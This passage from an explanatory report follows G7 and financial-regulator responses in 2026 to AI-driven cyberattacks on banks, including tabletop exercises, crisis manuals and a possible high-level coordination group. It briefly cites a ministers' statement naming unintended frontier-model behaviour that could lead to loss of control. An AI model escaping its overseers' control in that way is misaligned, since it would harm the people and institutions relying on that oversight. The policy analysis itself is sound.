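The picture looked worse six weeks later, when the IMF published its October report on financial stability. According to Colliander, the report found that in more than 70% of cases in 2026, software suppliers had barely had time to repair flaws before attackers used them, a share that had risen by 20 percentage points in a year. The IMF's percentage seems to cover only flaws that attackers did exploit, so it does not contradict Martin. It shows that successful attackers are moving faster, but it does not measure how many of the thousands of new flaws anyone has used.

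By then, hackers reportedly using advanced AI tools had exposed the personal data of at least 140,000 people in a series of attacks on large South Korean banks, including Shinhan and KB Kookmin. The thefts were serious, but a bank can lose customer records and still make its payments, so these attacks fell some way short of the chain of missed payments that central bankers fear most.

Supervisors had reason to doubt that banks could recover from something larger. In May, Sweden's financial regulator found that many of the 50 banks, insurers, payment firms and trading venues it had examined fell short of the EU's rules on digital resilience, including in their plans for crises and recovery. At the end of September, the regulator began visiting firms to see how they protect themselves against advanced AI models. Sweden is not in the G7, but its banks follow the same EU rules as French and German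 banks.

On the day the finance chiefs met in Bangkok, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said that banks could no longer assume their defences would withstand AI-driven attacks. The Bank was working with them on much deeper recovery plans, in line with what Bailey, its governor, had recommended to the G20.

### What the finance chiefs decided in Bangkok

The G7 finance chiefs met alongside the IMF's annual meetings, and Katayama told reporters the result the next day. Colliander, citing a Reuters report, writes that the ministers' deputies had discussed tabletop exercises on the most advanced AI models and the ministers then approved the proposal. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an imaginary crisis without touching live systems.

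An official at the Japanese finance ministry told Reuters that the exercises would simulate AI-driven cyberattacks and test how the financial authorities could respond. The authorities would use the results to check their existing procedures and revise their crisis manuals. Private financial institutions might take part, depending on the scenario, the official said.

The French presidency was much less specific. The Italian news agency Radiocor quotes a passage of the presidency's statement in *G7: comunicato, discussioni su rischi AI per settore finanziario* (2026). According to that passage, the ministers and governors "discussed" the effect of frontier models on cyber risk in finance and ways to strengthen their collective preparedness. The passage does not mention exercises, but Radiocor considered it a partial confirmation of a Financial Times report that the G7 might arrange some.

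This looks like a repeat of May, when Katayama announced "concrete measures" that were missing from the written text, but her account is better supported this time. The Financial Times had heard of the exercises, and an official in her ministry could explain their purpose. She was also describing something the ministers had already approved, whereas in May experts had yet to develop the measures. The French wording is compatible with her version, since a joint exercise is an obvious way to strengthen preparedness. But the public learned of the decision, as it had of the June deadline, mainly from Japanese officials.

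The accounts also differ on what the exercises are meant to test. Radiocor describes them as assessing how dangerous frontier AI agents are, which would require specialists with isolated computers and access to the models, not officials around a table. The Japanese version, in which the authorities test their own response, makes more sense for finance ministries and central banks.

According to EconoTimes, officials had given no date for the exercises by 17 October. They do not seem to have announced a date, scenario or list of participants by early December either. The reports also do not name an organiser. The CEG is the natural choice, because it ran the exercise in May and has since adopted a long-term exercise strategy.

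The Bangkok meeting only loosely fulfilled the leaders' first request, which was for the ministers and governors to coordinate with supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026), a summary from the last day of the summit, put this coordination first. Accounts of the meeting do not mention technology companies and describe banks only as possible participants in the exercises.

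### What a tabletop exercise could test

An exercise of this kind usually has a facilitator, who reads out new information at intervals and asks the participants what they would do. One based on the file-transfer program might go like this:

- **8 a.m. in Tokyo.** Three Japanese banks find intruders on their file servers. Should the Japanese authorities warn Frankfurt and London now, or wait until they know which program is at fault?
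- **Two hours later.** One of the banks wants to shut down its payment service. Which foreign authorities does it have to warn, and can anyone tell it to wait?
- **That afternoon.** The supplier issues a patch but can help only half of its customers before Monday. Who decides which banks come first?
- **The next morning.** Attackers have a new exploit that gets round the temporary protection many banks installed overnight. Do yesterday's decisions still hold?

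The first three questions would also arise with human attackers. AI mostly changes the fourth, because the authorities may have only hours between waves of attacks, while their crisis manuals might be written for gaps of days. For example, if a manual requires seven authorities to agree on a joint public statement, the exercise could show that the statement would be out of date before they approved it.

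The plan to revise the manuals is the most useful detail in the Japanese account. Some of the officials who learn from an exercise will have changed jobs by the time of a real attack, but their successors can still use a manual with the right telephone numbers and shorter approval times.

A tabletop exercise can't show whether a bank can rebuild its servers from bare metal or how long it would take to install a patch, because participants only say that they would do these things. The drills Katayama described in July, using actual AI models at financial institutions, could test far more of this, though a badly run one could interrupt real services.

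### The digital ministers and the high-level group

Five days after the Bangkok meeting, the G7's digital and technology ministers met online to discuss AI security and the protection of young people. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) describes the statement on AI security in detail in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, based on the Japanese government's provisional translation. France, the host, issued the document as a chair's statement, so it commits the other members less than the joint declaration they had issued in May.

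The statement divides the risks of frontier models into cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, and misuse by malicious actors for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The ministers discussed what developers could do about these risks at every stage, including before putting a model on the market.

They also saw a need for G7 members to coordinate in identifying risks and incidents and sharing information about them. They preferred to draw on existing work, such as that of international standards bodies, the OECD and the network of institutes that test advanced AI, and on the voluntary reporting scheme of the Hiroshima AI Process. On 2 October, 31 organisations published reports under the scheme's revised version, up from 19 in the first round in 2025.

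The most relevant passage for banks is about the G7 itself. A footnote in the statement lists four existing channels:

| Group | Place in the G7 |
|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | Not described |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cybersecurity agencies and centres |
| CEG | Finance track, under the French presidency |
| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Foreign ministers' track, under the French presidency |

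The members considered several ways to coordinate these tracks better, including a dedicated high-level group. This group could also help when a serious and fast-moving development in frontier AI affects several sectors at once.

For example, a company could release a model with skills like those of Mythos and weak safeguards, and within two days attackers could be using it to break into banks, hospitals and telephone networks. Digital officials would know the developer, cybersecurity agencies would be analysing the flaws, the CEG's members would be watching payments, and diplomats would be talking to the country where the developer is based. A standing high-level group would make somebody responsible for getting them all on the same call.

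A fifth group could slow the work if the other four waited for its instructions, and its very senior members would be hard to assemble at short notice. At Evian the leaders had encouraged dialogue in "existing" G7 groups, so a new one would go further than they had asked. The October statement says only that members were able to consider the option. Still, it is the best public sign that governments had noticed the gap between the agencies and the financial authorities, four months after the leaders encouraged them to talk.

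The meeting followed up on Evian, but 春夏冬's account does not mention the platform of democracies on frontier AI that Macron had promised there. It does describe a French proposal for a different international platform, for scientific cooperation on the risks young people face online.

### What the expert groups published

In its press release of 31 July, the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2026) still listed its 2025 statement as its work on AI, and the reconnection annex published the same day continued a project that began before Mythos. The CEG may have shared information privately among its members, which would satisfy the first half of the leaders' request, but banks can't follow best practices they haven't seen.

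The Cybersecurity Working Group's main publication after the summit was about quantum computers. The group issued it to public and private organisations on 3 September, and ANSSI's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition* (2026) describes it as an urgent call to action. It fits the leaders' promise to keep preparing for quantum technology, but it covers every sector, while the promise concerned the financial system in particular.

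The group wants organisations to list the encryption they use, identify their critical systems, map how those systems depend on each other, and plan the transition in phases, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Some of this would also help against AI-driven attacks. A bank that has mapped its systems to prepare for new encryption can find more quickly where it runs a flawed file-transfer program.

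The group's second meeting of the year was due in the autumn, and the finance track's update of its AI dashboard in November.

### November and the American presidency

The foreign ministers met in Paris on 9 and 10 November. The leaders had given them no task in the AI paragraph, but the ministers' declaration shows how the G7 can follow up on a summit pledge. According to France Diplomatie's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers Meeting in Paris* (2026), they "took stock of progress" on supplying Ukraine with air defence and long-range weapons, which their governments had pledged at Evian. The leaders had not arranged a similar review of their requests on AI and finance.

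On the first day of that meeting, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The call is separate from the G7, and the United States, Google and Meta did not sign it. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", the same qualification the finance ministers had used in May. They set no deadlines. The platform Macron described at Evian may have become the Paris Call. The call could help banks if the alerts reach financial authorities quickly, but it does not include the United States, the government with the closest ties to the leading developers.

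The United States takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027. In the July press release, the US Treasury said it looked forward to "deepening practical cooperation" through the CEG during its presidency. It did not promise a particular exercise or paper, and the release came more than two months before the ministers approved the tabletop exercises in Bangkok.

The Treasury is well placed to organise the exercises, since it co-chairs the CEG and has worked directly with Anthropic. It could ask developers to help write a realistic scenario, which would also bring technology companies into the discussion, as the leaders wanted. But France will no longer set the agenda, and the public accounts of the Bangkok decision contain no date that would oblige the next presidency to hold the exercises in 2027.
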